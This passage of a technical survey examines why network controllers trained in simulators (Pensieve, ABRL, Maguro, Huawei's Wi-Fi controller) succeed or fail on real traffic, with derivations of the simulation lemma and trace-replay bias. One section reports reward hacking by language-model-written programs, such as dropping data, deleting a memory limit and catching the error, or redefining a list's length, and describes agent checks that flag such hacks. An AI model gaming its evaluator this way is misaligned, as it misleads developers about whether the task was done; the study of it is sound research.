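Pensieve maximizes bitrate, while BBA, MPC and Fugu all used SSIM, a measure of picture quality, on Puffer. Yan and colleagues judged every controller by SSIM. The same bitrate can produce a much better picture in a quiet scene than in a busy one, so a controller that maximizes bitrate wastes some of its data. This helps to explain Pensieve's low SSIM, but not why its average bitrate was also lower than BBA's. Pensieve spent less time stalled than BBA, but the difference was only 0.02% of viewing time,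 or about 0.7 seconds per hour. With a stall penalty of 4.3 and Puffer's two-second chunks, that adds about as much to the QoE score as a bitrate increase of 0.002 Mbit/s. Pensieve therefore probably didn't beat BBA by its own standard either, unless it changed bitrate much less often.

Pensieve also had less information than the other four controllers, which knew the SSIM of every available version of each upcoming chunk. Pensieve knew only the sizes. Yan and colleagues accept that Pensieve might have done better with access to SSIM, but they were unable to adapt it for the trial. Any controller that uses SSIM needs it calculated for every chunk, which adds about 40% to the computation needed for encoding.

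Their other explanation is that most of the original tests used a single video for both training and evaluation. A controller for live television has to handle chunks of constantly changing sizes, which is harder. The original paper included a version for multiple videos, which scored within 3.2% of the single-video version. That loss is small compared with a lead of 12% to 25%, but the comparison used one test video in the emulator, so it provides little evidence of how the controller would perform over months of television.

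In the Puffer trial, Pensieve's success in an emulator didn't carry over to real viewers. The trial doesn't show how much of Pensieve's poor performance came from the simulated network, because its reward and inputs may also have contributed, and a more realistic network simulator wouldn't have changed those.

### Facebook's production test

Facebook had meanwhile tested an RL controller, ABRL, on far more viewers (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019, *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*). ABRL's simulator calculated downloads and stalls the same way as Pensieve's. The main difference was the data, more than 100,000 traces from Facebook's video sessions. Each trace also included the throughput forecasts Facebook's software had made at the time and ended when the real viewer stopped watching.

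Facebook wanted a controller that beat the existing one on both bitrate and stalls. No fixed set of reward weights guarantees this, so Mao and colleagues at Facebook automated the search for weights. The search trained a policy with one set of weights, measured its bitrate and stalls on unseen traces in the simulator, and used the results to choose the next set.

They didn't deploy the neural network itself. They noticed that its choices were close to a linear rule,

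$$\text{target} = a \times \text{forecast throughput} + b \times \text{buffer level} + c,$$

and gave the player this rule instead, with the instruction to pick the highest available bitrate below the target. Engineers could read and check it. In the simulator, the simplification increased stalls by 0.8% on average and by 8.9% at the 95th percentile. Training a linear policy directly by RL produced worse results than the existing controller, so the neural network was useful even though it never reached a viewer.

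The live test lasted a week and covered more than 30 million sessions worldwide. ABRL increased the average bitrate by 1.6%, reduced stalls by 0.4% and increased watch time by 0.2%. On connections slower than 0.5 Mbit/s, the bitrate rose by 5.9% and stalls fell by 2.4%. The gain in bitrate was consistent throughout the week, but the overall change in stalls was much less certain. Yan and colleagues cite the test as finding no change in stalls beyond statistical noise.

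These gains are much smaller than Pensieve's 12% to 25%, but the move to real traffic wasn't the only difference between the tests. Pensieve's figures are for a combined QoE score on slow links. Facebook's test measured bitrate and stalls separately, mostly on desktops and laptops with good connections, and compared the new controller with one that its engineers had already tuned carefully. Small gains are also normal in production. In *Towards User-level QoE* (2025), a system that adjusts a bitrate rule to individual viewers raised bitrate by 0.1% and cut stall time by 1.3% in a test on 8% of a video service's traffic.

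ABRL is still good evidence that a simple simulator can produce a useful controller. It used real traces from the same service, a modest set of inputs and a final policy that was hard to exploit in strange ways. But the simulator was less reliable for predicting the kind of gain. Mao and colleagues at Facebook chose policies from the group that reduced stalls most in simulation, yet most of the live improvement was in bitrate. The linear approximation may have removed some of the expected reduction in stalls. They also acknowledge a discrepancy between the simulated buffer and real sessions.

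### Simulator-trained controllers that won on Puffer

Puffer itself later produced the best counterexample to the idea that RL controllers trained in simulators lose on real traffic. In *Practically High Performant Neural Adaptive Video Streaming*, Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a new RL controller in an extended version of Park's video simulator, using about 40,000 traces that Puffer had recorded in April and May 2021. Two versions, code-named Unagi and Maguro, then ran on Puffer from October 2022 to October 2023. *Plume* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, explains that Unagi had trained on randomly chosen traces and Maguro on a selection that gave rare conditions more weight.

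In a year-long comparison, the controllers streamed 58.9 years of video. Maguro stalled 78% less than a version of Fugu trained in February 2019 and 81% less than BBA. Its SSIM was 0.12 dB higher than Fugu's and 0.15 dB higher than BBA's. Its one disadvantage was larger changes in quality between chunks, which averaged 0.77 dB compared with 0.53 dB for Fugu. Unagi, which did not use the special selection of traces, also performed strongly.

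Simulator training alone therefore can't explain why Pensieve lost. Maguro and Unagi also learned from replayed traces, without even the low-level TCP information that Fugu used. But unlike Pensieve, they had a reward based on SSIM and were given the SSIM of upcoming chunks. This fits the view that Pensieve lost partly because of how its developers defined the task.

But Patel and colleagues also changed the neural network's structure, the reward scaling and the length of the history that the controller observes. In their simulator, Pensieve improved significantly when trained with Maguro's kind of trace selection, but it still couldn't match the new controller. Nobody has run an otherwise unchanged Pensieve with SSIM on Puffer, so how much each change contributed to the improvement is unknown.

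### Beyond Puffer's audience

Maguro and Unagi were trained on traces from the same service on which they later won. Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues (2025) tested them elsewhere in *Into the Wild*. Their platform, ABR-Arena, runs Puffer's streaming software on rented cloud servers in Zurich, Ohio, São Paulo and Mumbai. Between February and June 2025, they paid 11,156 people from 93 countries through the crowdsourcing service Amazon Mechanical Turk to watch video, and assigned each session to a controller at random. The experiment cost about $500.

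Every controller stalled more on ABR-Arena than on Puffer, and their ranking changed. Maguro and Unagi both beat Fugu on Puffer, but on ABR-Arena their stall ratios were 277% and 265% higher than Fugu's. In São Paulo both stalled for more than 3% of the time. BBA, the worst of the four on Puffer, stalled as much as Fugu on ABR-Arena but had lower picture quality. Fugu's stall ratio was 86% higher in São Paulo than in Ohio, but its results varied much less between locations than those of the RL controllers.

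Hoffman and colleagues suspect that Puffer's results suffer from survivorship bias, because people whose video keeps stalling stop using the site and people with good connections come back, leaving an audience that is easier to serve. As evidence they point to the February 2019 version of Fugu, which nobody has retrained but whose stall ratio was roughly 50% lower in February 2025 than in its first month. Faster home connections could also explain some of that improvement, and the data don't separate the two causes. Paid viewers avoid the problem because they have a reason to stay whatever the quality.

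Survivorship bias would make Puffer's comparisons less informative about other audiences, though they would still be fair, since all the controllers serve the same audience at any given time. It could also have affected the training data. Fugu learned from sessions in 2019, soon after the site had launched and attracted a diverse group of viewers, while the traces for Maguro and Unagi date from 2021. If the audience had already narrowed by then, the RL controllers had fewer examples of bad connections to learn from, and Fugu's advantage on ABR-Arena may come partly from its older data.

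The experiment was small compared with Puffer. It collected 510 hours of video, including 302 from Zurich and only 20 from Mumbai. Sessions averaged 2 minutes and 45 seconds, so each controller had about 110 sessions in Mumbai. The short sessions may also exaggerate stalls, because every session starts with an empty buffer and a single five-second stall takes up 3% of an average-length session. Hoffman and colleagues averaged the stall ratios of individual sessions, which gives a short, bad session as much weight as a long, smooth one. Puffer's standard figure divides total stall time by total viewing time. The server in Ohio also recorded more stalls than Puffer, so the change of region probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

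These problems affect all four controllers, so they don't easily explain why the RL controllers' performance suffered so much more. However, a controller that depends on a long history might be at a disadvantage in short sessions. Maguro and Unagi use the last 30 chunks, or about a minute of video, while Fugu uses the last eight and can also use TCP's measurements as soon as the connection opens.

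ABR-Arena also can't show whether the problem was the simulator or unrepresentative training traces. The simulator may have left out a mechanism that hardly matters on Puffer's connections but matters a great deal on worse ones, or it may have been good enough and the controllers had never trained on such connections. Retraining the same RL controllers on traces from São Paulo and testing them again would help to distinguish these explanations, but Hoffman and colleagues leave new training data to future work.

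### Office and campus Wi-Fi

Outside video, Huawei has run an RL controller on working Wi-Fi networks. In an office building or on a campus, many access points share a small number of radio channels, and neighbouring access points on the same channel have to take turns sending. An access point can also combine several channels into a wider one to send faster, but it then competes with more neighbours. Huawei's controller chooses a channel and a channel width for every access point and updates them every ten minutes.

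*From Design to Deployment of Zero-touch Deep Reinforcement Learning WLANs* (Iacoboaiea, Krolikowski and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy that was trained in a simulator because it needed more than a million interactions, which would take about 19 years at one every ten minutes. Historical logs were little help because the old system changed the settings only once a day, and only in ways that its own algorithm favoured. Packet-level simulators such as ns-3 were too slow, so the researchers wrote a much simpler one, and training took about eight hours of GPU time.

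The simulator treats two access points as neighbours if one receives the other's signal above a certain strength, and as separate otherwise. Iacoboaiea and colleagues set this threshold at −82 dBm (a measure of signal power) because the simulated interference then best matched measurements from the real network. To see how much errors would matter, they trained the controller on exact signal strengths and tested it on distorted ones. When every signal was made 8 decibels too weak, the controller underestimated interference, and the penalty it was trained to minimize rose by 22%. The penalty rose by only 2% when every signal was made 8 decibels too strong. They concluded that a simulator for this problem should err on the side of too much interference.

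They then tested the controller over several months on a campus network in Nanjing with 30 access points and several thousand devices, running it in some weeks and a conventional optimizer in others. At the same overall load, the RL controller spread the load more evenly, reducing the use of the busiest channels and increasing channel use at a typical access point. *The long and winding road to Deep Autonomous Networks*, an earlier report by the same team, shows the same pattern on a network with 34 access points and about 1,000 devices a day.

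This is a success for a crude simulator with one carefully fitted parameter, but the comparison is weaker evidence than the video trials. Traffic differs from week to week, and Iacoboaiea and colleagues could only partly correct for this by comparing periods with the same average load. The result also describes how busy the channels were, while users care more about speed and delay. The biggest problem is that the conventional optimizer set the channels once a day from a forecast, while the RL controller could react to current traffic every ten minutes. A hand-written rule that could react as often might have achieved much of the improvement.

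## How does a small simulator error become a bad controller?

Huawei's crude Wi-Fi simulator produced a useful controller, while an emulator running real transport software produced a version of Fugu that failed with real viewers. A simulator's level of detail is therefore a poor guide to how well its controllers will work. Its average error is also a poor guide, because small errors can build up over many decisions and training can steer a policy towards whichever errors raise its score.

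### How errors build up

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far a policy's simulated score can be from its real one. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the standard version. Take one policy, and assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1. Let $V(s)$ be the policy's expected discounted total reward in the real system, starting from state $s$, and let $\hat V(s)$ be the same quantity in the simulator. The simulator has two kinds of error:

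- Its expected reward for a step is wrong by at most $\epsilon_R$.
- Its probabilities for the next state are wrong by at most $\epsilon_T$, adding up the absolute errors over all possible next states (the L1 distance). Probabilities sum to 1, so every excess has a matching shortfall, and at most $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability is in the wrong place.

The value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

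$$V(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, V(s').$$

Subtracting the simulator's version of this equation gives

$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \big[R(s) - \hat R(s)\big] + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[P(s' \mid s) - \hat P(s' \mid s)\big] V(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s) \big[V(s') - \hat V(s')\big].$$

The reward term is at most $\epsilon_R$. For the transition term, every state is worth between 0 and $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, so misplacing $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability changes the result by at most $\gamma\epsilon_T / (2(1-\gamma))$. The last term is the same difference in value one step later, discounted by $\gamma$. If $D$ is the largest difference in any state, then

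$$D \le \epsilon_R + \frac{\gamma \epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma \epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, which makes the highest possible total 100. If the rewards are exactly right and $\epsilon_T = 0.01$, the bound is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.01}{2 \times 0.01^2} = 49.5.$$

A simulator that produces the wrong next state once in 200 steps could therefore give an estimate of a policy's value that is off by half the scale. A reward error of 0.01 per step would add at most 1 point of error. Transition errors are much more dangerous because a wrong state affects all the rewards that follow.

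The bound also grows with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the controller. For a congestion controller that acts every 10 milliseconds, $\gamma = 0.99$ covers about one second. At $\gamma = 0.995$, which covers about two seconds, the same transition error gives a bound of 199 on a scale of 200.

### Why the lemma is seldom useful as a guarantee

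The derivation assumes the worst at every step. It even counts some errors twice, because it lets the simulator misplace another 0.5% of the probability at each step without accounting for what it has already misplaced. Lobel and Parr instead tracked how much the real and simulated distributions still overlap, which is at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$ after $t$ steps. This gives a smaller bound,

$$D \le \frac{2(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_R + \gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2 + \gamma(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_T},$$

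or about 33 points in the example. They proved that no smaller bound is possible by constructing a case that reaches it. The case has two states, one that pays 1 at every step and one that pays nothing, and neither system ever leaves the state that pays nothing. One system also stays in the good state forever, while the other has a 0.5% chance per step of falling into the bad one.

Real networks usually recover, which the lemma doesn't account for. A player that stalls refills its buffer, and a sender that loses packets slows down until the queue drains. If the system had a 10% chance per step of returning to the good state, a simulator that left out the falls from that state would be wrong by about 4 points instead of 33.

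Developers also cannot measure $\epsilon_T$, because it is the largest error in any state, including states that nobody has observed. The L1 distance can reach its maximum of 2 even when continuous quantities differ only slightly. If a simulator predicts a delay of exactly 40.0 milliseconds and the real delay is exactly 40.1, the two distributions don't overlap and the distance is 2. In the example, the standard bound exceeds the whole scale once $\epsilon_T$ passes about 0.02.

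Lobel and Parr show that a controller trained in the simulator can lose up to twice the value error, because the simulator may score the best real policy too low and the policy that training picks too high. Under their bound, this loss can be up to 66 points out of 100. The lemma is more useful for showing which errors to worry about, which are those that change the state for a long time.

### States that the old controller never reached

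Developers usually check a simulator against recordings of an existing controller. A new controller may behave differently enough to reach conditions that the recordings don't contain.

In a simple example, a link alternates between slow steps, when it can carry 10 packets, and fast steps, when it can carry 30. Packets that have to wait go into a buffer with room for four, and the link drops any that don't fit. The simulator leaves out the buffer's limit, so it never drops a packet. The controller chooses a constant sending rate, and it earns one point for each packet delivered and loses three for each one dropped.

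| Packets sent per step | Simulated score over two steps | Real score over two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 14 | 28 | 28 |
| 16 | 32 | 24 |
| 20 | 40 | 16 |

At 20 packets per step, 10 packets have to wait during the slow step. The real buffer holds four of them and the link drops six. Over two steps the link delivers 34 packets and loses six, for a score of 16.

If the old controller never sent more than 14 packets per step, the simulator reproduces that controller's recordings perfectly. The missing limit is also harmless for any new controller that stays at or below 14. But if training can try rates up to 20, the new controller will learn to send 20, which in reality gets no more reward than sending 8.

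*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a second version of the simulation lemma that separates these effects. It bounds the error by the sum of two terms, one for the simulator's errors on the recorded data and one for how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data. In the queue example, all of the error comes from the difference between the policies. Developers can limit this error by keeping the new policy close to the old one, as *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes, but this also limits how much the new policy can improve.

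The problem is especially clear in learned simulators. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of unexpected AI behaviour, retells an experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to avoid fireballs inside a neural network that imitated the video game Doom. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing and extinguished fireballs as they formed. Nothing like this happens in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually fails there because it depends on states far from the simulator's training data.

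### Selecting the policies with inflated scores

Even random errors become a problem when developers choose the policy with the highest simulated score. Suppose 100 policies would all score exactly 50 in the real system, and each simulated score has an independent random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The average simulated score is about 50, so the simulator seems unbiased. But the highest of the 100 scores will be about 55 on average, so the developer will expect about 55 from a policy that actually scores 50. With 10,000 policies, the highest score would average almost 58.

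So far this only makes the forecast wrong, because all the policies are equally good. Now suppose that 50 of them have a true score of 50, and the simulator's error for these has a standard deviation of only 1. The other 50 have a true score of 45, but they rely on a badly modelled part of the system, so the error for these has a standard deviation of 5. The best simulated score is about 52 in the first group and 56 in the second, so the search will nearly always pick a policy from the second group, which is 5 points worse.

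Running more simulations reduces error only if the error comes from chance, such as which traces the simulator draws. In *ReForge*, the system that uses a language model to revise bitrate rules, a policy's average score over 8,192 simulated sessions varies by 0.026 from one random seed to another, but a revision needs an average improvement of only 0.01 to be accepted. *ReForge* therefore replays the same sessions with the old and new rules, which cancels out most of the chance variation. It also uses a different seed from the one that produced the results given to the language model. However, if the simulator always scores a policy too high because it leaves something out, the error will be the same in every replay.

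RL makes selection more powerful than testing policies at random, because each update moves the policy towards higher simulated scores. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that were supposed to learn to win small battles in StarCraft II. The rewards rose, and the researchers thought training was going well. When they watched the battles, they found the agents had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought competently. The reward correctly measured winning, so improving the reward formula would not have revealed the problem.

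A simulator's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether its errors will produce a bad controller. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) tested a learned simulator of a cart balancing a pole. A controller that used the simulator to plan earned a reward of 176. They then adjusted the simulator's last layer, which has about 1% of its parameters, searching for small changes that would make the controller worse without making the predictions worse. The reward fell to 98, while the simulator's score for predicting the next state slightly improved. Because they searched for these changes deliberately, the experiment shows that such errors are possible, not that they are common. But RL also involves a deliberate search, which changes the policy instead of the simulator.

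Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still get one crucial transition wrong, and that a policy can learn to visit that transition repeatedly. They propose training the simulator against an opponent that searches for the policy whose simulated and real values differ most, so that the simulator learns to reduce that difference. In experiments on simple control tasks, this reduced errors in the most important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. Applying it to a network would mean collecting real data on the opponent's policies, which may be the ones an operator doesn't want to run.

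### When is an omission harmless?

An omission is harmless if it doesn't change the ordering of the available actions or policies in the states that the controller will reach. The simulated scores themselves can be wrong. With $G(\pi)$ again standing for a policy's sim-to-real gap, the simulated difference between two policies is

$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi_1) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi_2) = \big[J_{\text{real}}(\pi_1) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi_2)\big] + \big[G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2)\big].$$

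If both policies have the same gap, it doesn't affect which one looks better, however large it is. Suppose a simulator leaves out two milliseconds of processing that every request needs on every server. All load balancers will look two milliseconds too fast, but their ranking will be correct, provided that the processing doesn't use up server capacity and the balancers don't base decisions on the absolute delay. In the queue example, sending 20 packets is really 12 points worse than sending 14, but its gap is 24 points larger, so it looks 12 points better in the simulator.

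A simulator that ranks finished policies correctly is enough for choosing among them, but training also depends on how it ranks individual actions, because RL compares actions in each state. If the simulator leaves out something and this makes the worse of two actions look better in a state that the controller often reaches, the controller will learn the worse action.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar idea precise. RL evaluates a policy by adding the immediate reward to the discounted expected value of the next state. Two models are equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if this calculation gives the same result in both, even if the models differ in every other respect. Dann and colleagues give the example of a room with a television showing static. A simulator without the static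 predicts the room's appearance badly, but it is perfect for training a robot whose task has nothing to do with the television.

This standard is stricter than preserving the order because the values themselves must match, but it shows how the requirements depend on the controller. Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies or value functions to the set can only reduce the number of equivalent models. With enough of both, only a perfect model remains. The queue follows the same pattern: for sending rates up to 14, any simulated buffer of four or more packets gives the right scores, but adding a rate of 16 rules out every size except four.

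A simulator's accuracy in states that no policy visits does not help the controller. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) observe that an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or may never encounter the errors of an inaccurate one. Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 simulators of the cart-pole system and found no clear relationship between accuracy over the whole range of states and the controller's reward.

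The researchers also tried giving more weight in training to states near the path of an expert controller, which improved the reward when data were scarce. But when they used only data very close to that path, the reward fell, because the controller sometimes strayed from it and the simulator couldn't predict what would happen next.

Controller rankings also depend on the network where the controllers run. *ReForge* compared three learned bitrate controllers with two hand-written ones in a trace-driven simulator. On each of five sets of traces like those used in training, a learned controller was best. On four other sets, from 3G, 4G, 5G and Wi-Fi networks, a learned controller was best on only one. RobustMPC was best on two, and a controller based on fuzzy logic was best on the 5G traces, where it scored 4.0 and the best learned controller scored 1.6. The simulator's rules were the same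 throughout, so a ranking on one kind of network is weak evidence for the ranking on another.

### Controllers written by language models

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used language models to write controllers as ordinary code. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop. A language model receives the problem and some earlier programs, then writes a new program or edits an old one. An evaluator, usually a simulator, runs the program on a set of workloads and scores it. The system stores the result, chooses which programs to build on, and repeats.

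Cheng and colleagues tried three such systems on ten problems, with up to 100 rounds per run. Most runs took a few hours and cost less than $30. One problem was to spread the parts of a large AI model, called experts, across graphics processors so that each does a similar amount of work. The best program calculated a new arrangement in 1.5 milliseconds, 13 times faster than an AI company's private version, and balanced the load equally well. The simulator for this problem had 168 lines of code. They also report 49% shorter queues at similar throughput for congestion control in data centres, measured in ns-3. *Congestion Control System Optimization with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the approach to BBR, an existing congestion controller with more than 1,000 lines of code, by having the model modify it instead of writing a new one.

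Code is easier to read than a neural network, and Cheng and colleagues say that they readily understood the programs in all their case studies. But a program can also do things that a neural network cannot. A neural network that outputs sending rates can exploit a simulator only through the rates it chooses. Generated code may be able to skip part of the task or change the program that scores it. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the developer wanted. Researchers have documented several cases:

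- **Ignored experts.** A program for the load-balancing problem achieved an excellent balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. Cheng and colleagues then required at least one copy of every expert.
- **Missing data.** A program that was supposed to find cheap routes for copying data between clouds left out some of the data, which cut the cost by 90%.
- **A deleted limit.** A program that assigned AI models to processors deleted the variable that held the memory limit. This caused an error when the code checked the limit, but the program caught the error and carried on.
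- **A redefined length.** A user of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving code, said that it had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which reports the case, describes reward hacking as a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments.

A single exploit can spread through the whole search because later programs are built from high-scoring ones, as *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns. In its system, Vesper, a second AI agent reads each program that passes the evaluation, and the system doesn't build on those the agent identifies as hacks. AlphaEvolve's developers used an agent to look for loopholes before the search began. It found many common ones, but new hacks still often appeared during the search. Cheng and colleagues recommend letting the model edit only the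 code it is supposed to improve. They found that hacks were more frequent and more subtle when it could rewrite whole files.

These precautions protect the scoring program, but they don't make the simulator more accurate. In the queue example, a program that sends 20 packets per step doesn't break any rules or change any limits. A reviewer who reads only the code would have no reason to reject it, because the mistake is in the simulator. Testing on varied workloads doesn't help either if they all run in a simulator with an unlimited buffer.

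Developers can reduce the risk by narrowing the search. Cheng and colleagues note that the fidelity an evaluator needs depends on the range of solutions searched, as in the queue example. In *ReForge*, the language model can write only the rules that decide which of five existing controllers picks the next bitrate, so it cannot create a new way of choosing bitrates that exploits the simulator. Its rules can still favour a controller whose simulated score is too high. In *ReForge*'s emulator test, the final rules and three alternatives ranked in the same order as in the simulator, but the test used only 27 traces and no real network paths.

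## What goes wrong when recorded traffic is replayed for a new controller?

A trace-driven simulator replays network conditions recorded in real sessions, but the recorded throughput depends on the choices of the controller that was running at the time. A new controller on the same network at the same moment might have obtained a different throughput, in which case the simulator calculates the wrong download times. The error can be large enough to make the worse of two controllers look better.

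### The assumption inside the buffer update

Bitrate simulators usually track the player's buffer with the rule

$$b' = \max\left(0,\; b - \frac{s}{c}\right) + T .$$

Here $b$ is the number of seconds of video in the buffer when the player requests a chunk, $s$ is the chunk's size in megabits, and $c$ is the trace's throughput in megabits per second. The download takes $s/c$ seconds, and if that is longer than $b$, playback stalls for the difference. The finished chunk then adds $T$ seconds of video, bringing the buffer to $b'$.

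The new controller chooses $s$, but $c$ comes from the trace and stays the same whatever the controller chooses. This is the exogenous trace assumption. It would be reasonable if $c$ were the link's capacity, but a player usually records the chunk's size divided by its download time, and the link carries little or no video for part of that time.

Suppose every download takes 0.4 seconds for the request to reach the server and the transfer to get up to speed, plus the chunk's size divided by 6 Mbit/s. A 1 Mbit chunk takes 0.57 seconds, so the player records a throughput of 1.76 Mbit/s. If a simulator replays that rate for a 6 Mbit chunk, it predicts a download time of 3.4 seconds, when the real time would be 1.4 seconds.

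If each chunk holds two seconds of video, downloading a large one shrinks the simulated buffer by 1.4 seconds but adds 0.6 seconds to the real one. Starting from 10 seconds of video, the simulated player has 3 seconds left after five large chunks and stalls on the sixth. The real player has 13 seconds after five and is in no danger of stalling. A developer relying on the simulation would reject the new controller for choosing a quality that the network could easily support.

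The bias can also go the other way:

| Recorded chunk | Recorded throughput | New chunk | Predicted download | Real download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Mbit | 1.76 Mbit/s | 6 Mbit | 3.4 s | 1.4 s |
| 6 Mbit | 4.29 Mbit/s | 1 Mbit | 0.23 s | 0.57 s |

The optimistic error in the second row matters if, for instance, a developer cuts a live stream into half-second chunks of 1 Mbit each to reduce its delay. The simulated buffer gains 0.27 seconds per chunk, while the real one loses 0.07 seconds per chunk and eventually runs out.

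The error is small when the two controllers make similar choices. If the old controller had fetched a 5 Mbit chunk, replay would predict 1.48 seconds for the 6 Mbit chunk, which is 6% too long.

In *Veritas*, Bothra, Gao and colleagues (2022) measured how payload size affects throughput on a real TCP connection, using payloads from 2 kilobytes to 4 megabytes over an emulated link with a constant 18 Mbit/s. Small payloads had much lower throughput than the link could provide, while large ones came close to it. Between roughly 64 kilobytes and 1 megabyte, throughput varied widely even for payloads of the same size, because TCP may slow down again after a pause between transfers.

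### Why more data does not remove the bias

It is hard to correct the replayed throughput by learning from the logs how download time depends on chunk size, because bitrate controllers choose larger chunks when the network is faster. *Pitfalls of data-driven networking* (Sruthi, Rao and Ribeiro, 2020) gives a simple example. A link runs at either 1 or 2 megabytes per second, and the controller always picks a 1-megabyte chunk at the lower speed and a 2-megabyte chunk at the higher one, so every download takes one second. A model fitted to this log would wrongly predict that size has no effect on download time, and a million more sessions would increase the statistical confidence in that prediction without correcting it.

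The bandwidth here is a confounder, meaning it influences both the size the controller chooses and the time the download takes. It is latent because the log doesn't contain it. The log shows how long downloads took when the old controller chose a given size. A simulator must predict how long they would take if a new controller requested that size in conditions where the old one would have chosen a different size.

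Bothra and colleagues tested whether this affects Fugu's neural network for predicting download times. They trained it on 100 emulated sessions in which MPC chose the bitrates. Half the sessions had up to 0.3 Mbit/s of bandwidth, and half had 9 to 10 Mbit/s. In this data, larger chunks did not consistently take longer to download. On a new slow connection, the neural network was accurate for the low-quality chunk that MPC would have picked, but it predicted far too short a time for a high-quality one.

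They deliberately made the two groups of connections extremely different, but the problem persisted with a more natural mixture. When they trained the network on MPC sessions averaging between 0.5 and 10 Mbit/s and tested it on sessions with random bitrates, it underestimated the download time by at least 5.8 seconds for 10% of chunks, and the worst error was 35 seconds.

This is consistent with Fugu's success in the Puffer trial. A controller that rarely considers an extreme choice seldom needs an accurate prediction for it, and Fugu learned from many kinds of connection. It also had TCP's own measurements, while the network Bothra and colleagues describe predicts from the sizes and times of earlier chunks.

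Replay can also mispredict download times when bandwidth changes during a download. Suppose a link will run at 8 Mbit/s for one more second and then drop to 2 Mbit/s. A 4 Mbit chunk finishes in half a second, so the old player records 8 Mbit/s. A 12 Mbit chunk requested at the same moment would take three seconds and average 4 Mbit/s, but replaying the recorded rate predicts 1.5 seconds. The old player may have downloaded nothing after the first half-second, in which case its log doesn't show the drop.

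These errors also spread through the session. If a chunk takes longer to download than it did in the recording, the next request starts later and may get different bandwidth. The buffer level is different too, so the controller may choose a different chunk size. One changed decision can therefore make the rest of the recording unrepresentative.

Choosing every bitrate at random would break the direct link between bandwidth and size, but Sruthi and colleagues found that this was not enough, because the start time of each chunk still depends on how long the previous one took, and therefore on earlier sizes and bandwidths. They got better predictions by also estimating the hidden state of the network. In their test case, the bandwidth alternated between two known levels with a known period, and only the session's starting point in the cycle was unknown. Real bandwidth is much less regular, so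 their experiment mainly demonstrates the problem.

### Correcting an estimate with matching decisions

In an earlier paper, *Biases in data-driven networking, and what to do about them*, Bartulovic, Jiang and colleagues (2017) warned that the controller used during data collection skews a trace-driven evaluation, and that some groups of users may have too little data for a reliable estimate. They proposed the doubly robust estimator, a method from causal inference, as a remedy.

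The estimator starts with a model's prediction for the new controller's choice. It then corrects the prediction using those log entries where the old controller happened to make the same choice. For $n$ log entries it calculates

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat r(x_i, \pi(x_i)) + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{a_i = \pi(x_i)\}}{p(a_i \mid x_i)}\big(r_i - \hat r(x_i, a_i)\big)\right].$$

In entry $i$, $x_i$ describes the conditions, $a_i$ is the action the old controller took, $r_i$ is the recorded result, and $\pi(x_i)$ is the action the new controller would have taken. $\hat r$ is the model's prediction of the result. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the two controllers choose the same action and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the old controller's probability of choosing $a_i$.

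Suppose that in 100 entries from the earlier example, the old controller chose the 6 Mbit chunk at random 20% of the time. The new controller would always choose it. The model predicts 3.4 seconds, but the 20 matching downloads took 1.4 seconds each. Each contributes a correction of $(1.4 - 3.4)/0.2 = -10$ seconds. Averaged over all 100 entries, the correction is −2 seconds, and the estimate becomes 1.4 seconds, which is right. The method is called doubly robust because it gives the right answer on average if either the model or the probabilities are correct.

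Using the log to correct the replay requires that the old controller sometimes made the new controller's choice, preferably often. Hand-written bitrate rules normally make the same choice every time in the same conditions, so many other choices have zero probability of appearing in the log, and the log can't be used to correct for them. Long sessions make this worse. If two controllers have a one-in-five chance of agreeing on each chunk, independent of the other chunks, they agree on ten in a row about once in ten million attempts.

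Sruthi and colleagues point out that Bartulovic and colleagues applied the idea to a constant bandwidth. They corrected for the lower throughput of small chunks but did not model how the controller chooses chunk sizes according to bandwidth. The later methods try to recover the hidden conditions, so they can simulate a whole session with choices that never appear in its log.

### CausalSim's model of a trace

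Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2023), in *CausalSim*, separate each recorded step into the part that the controller affected and the part that it didn't. Their model has two equations:

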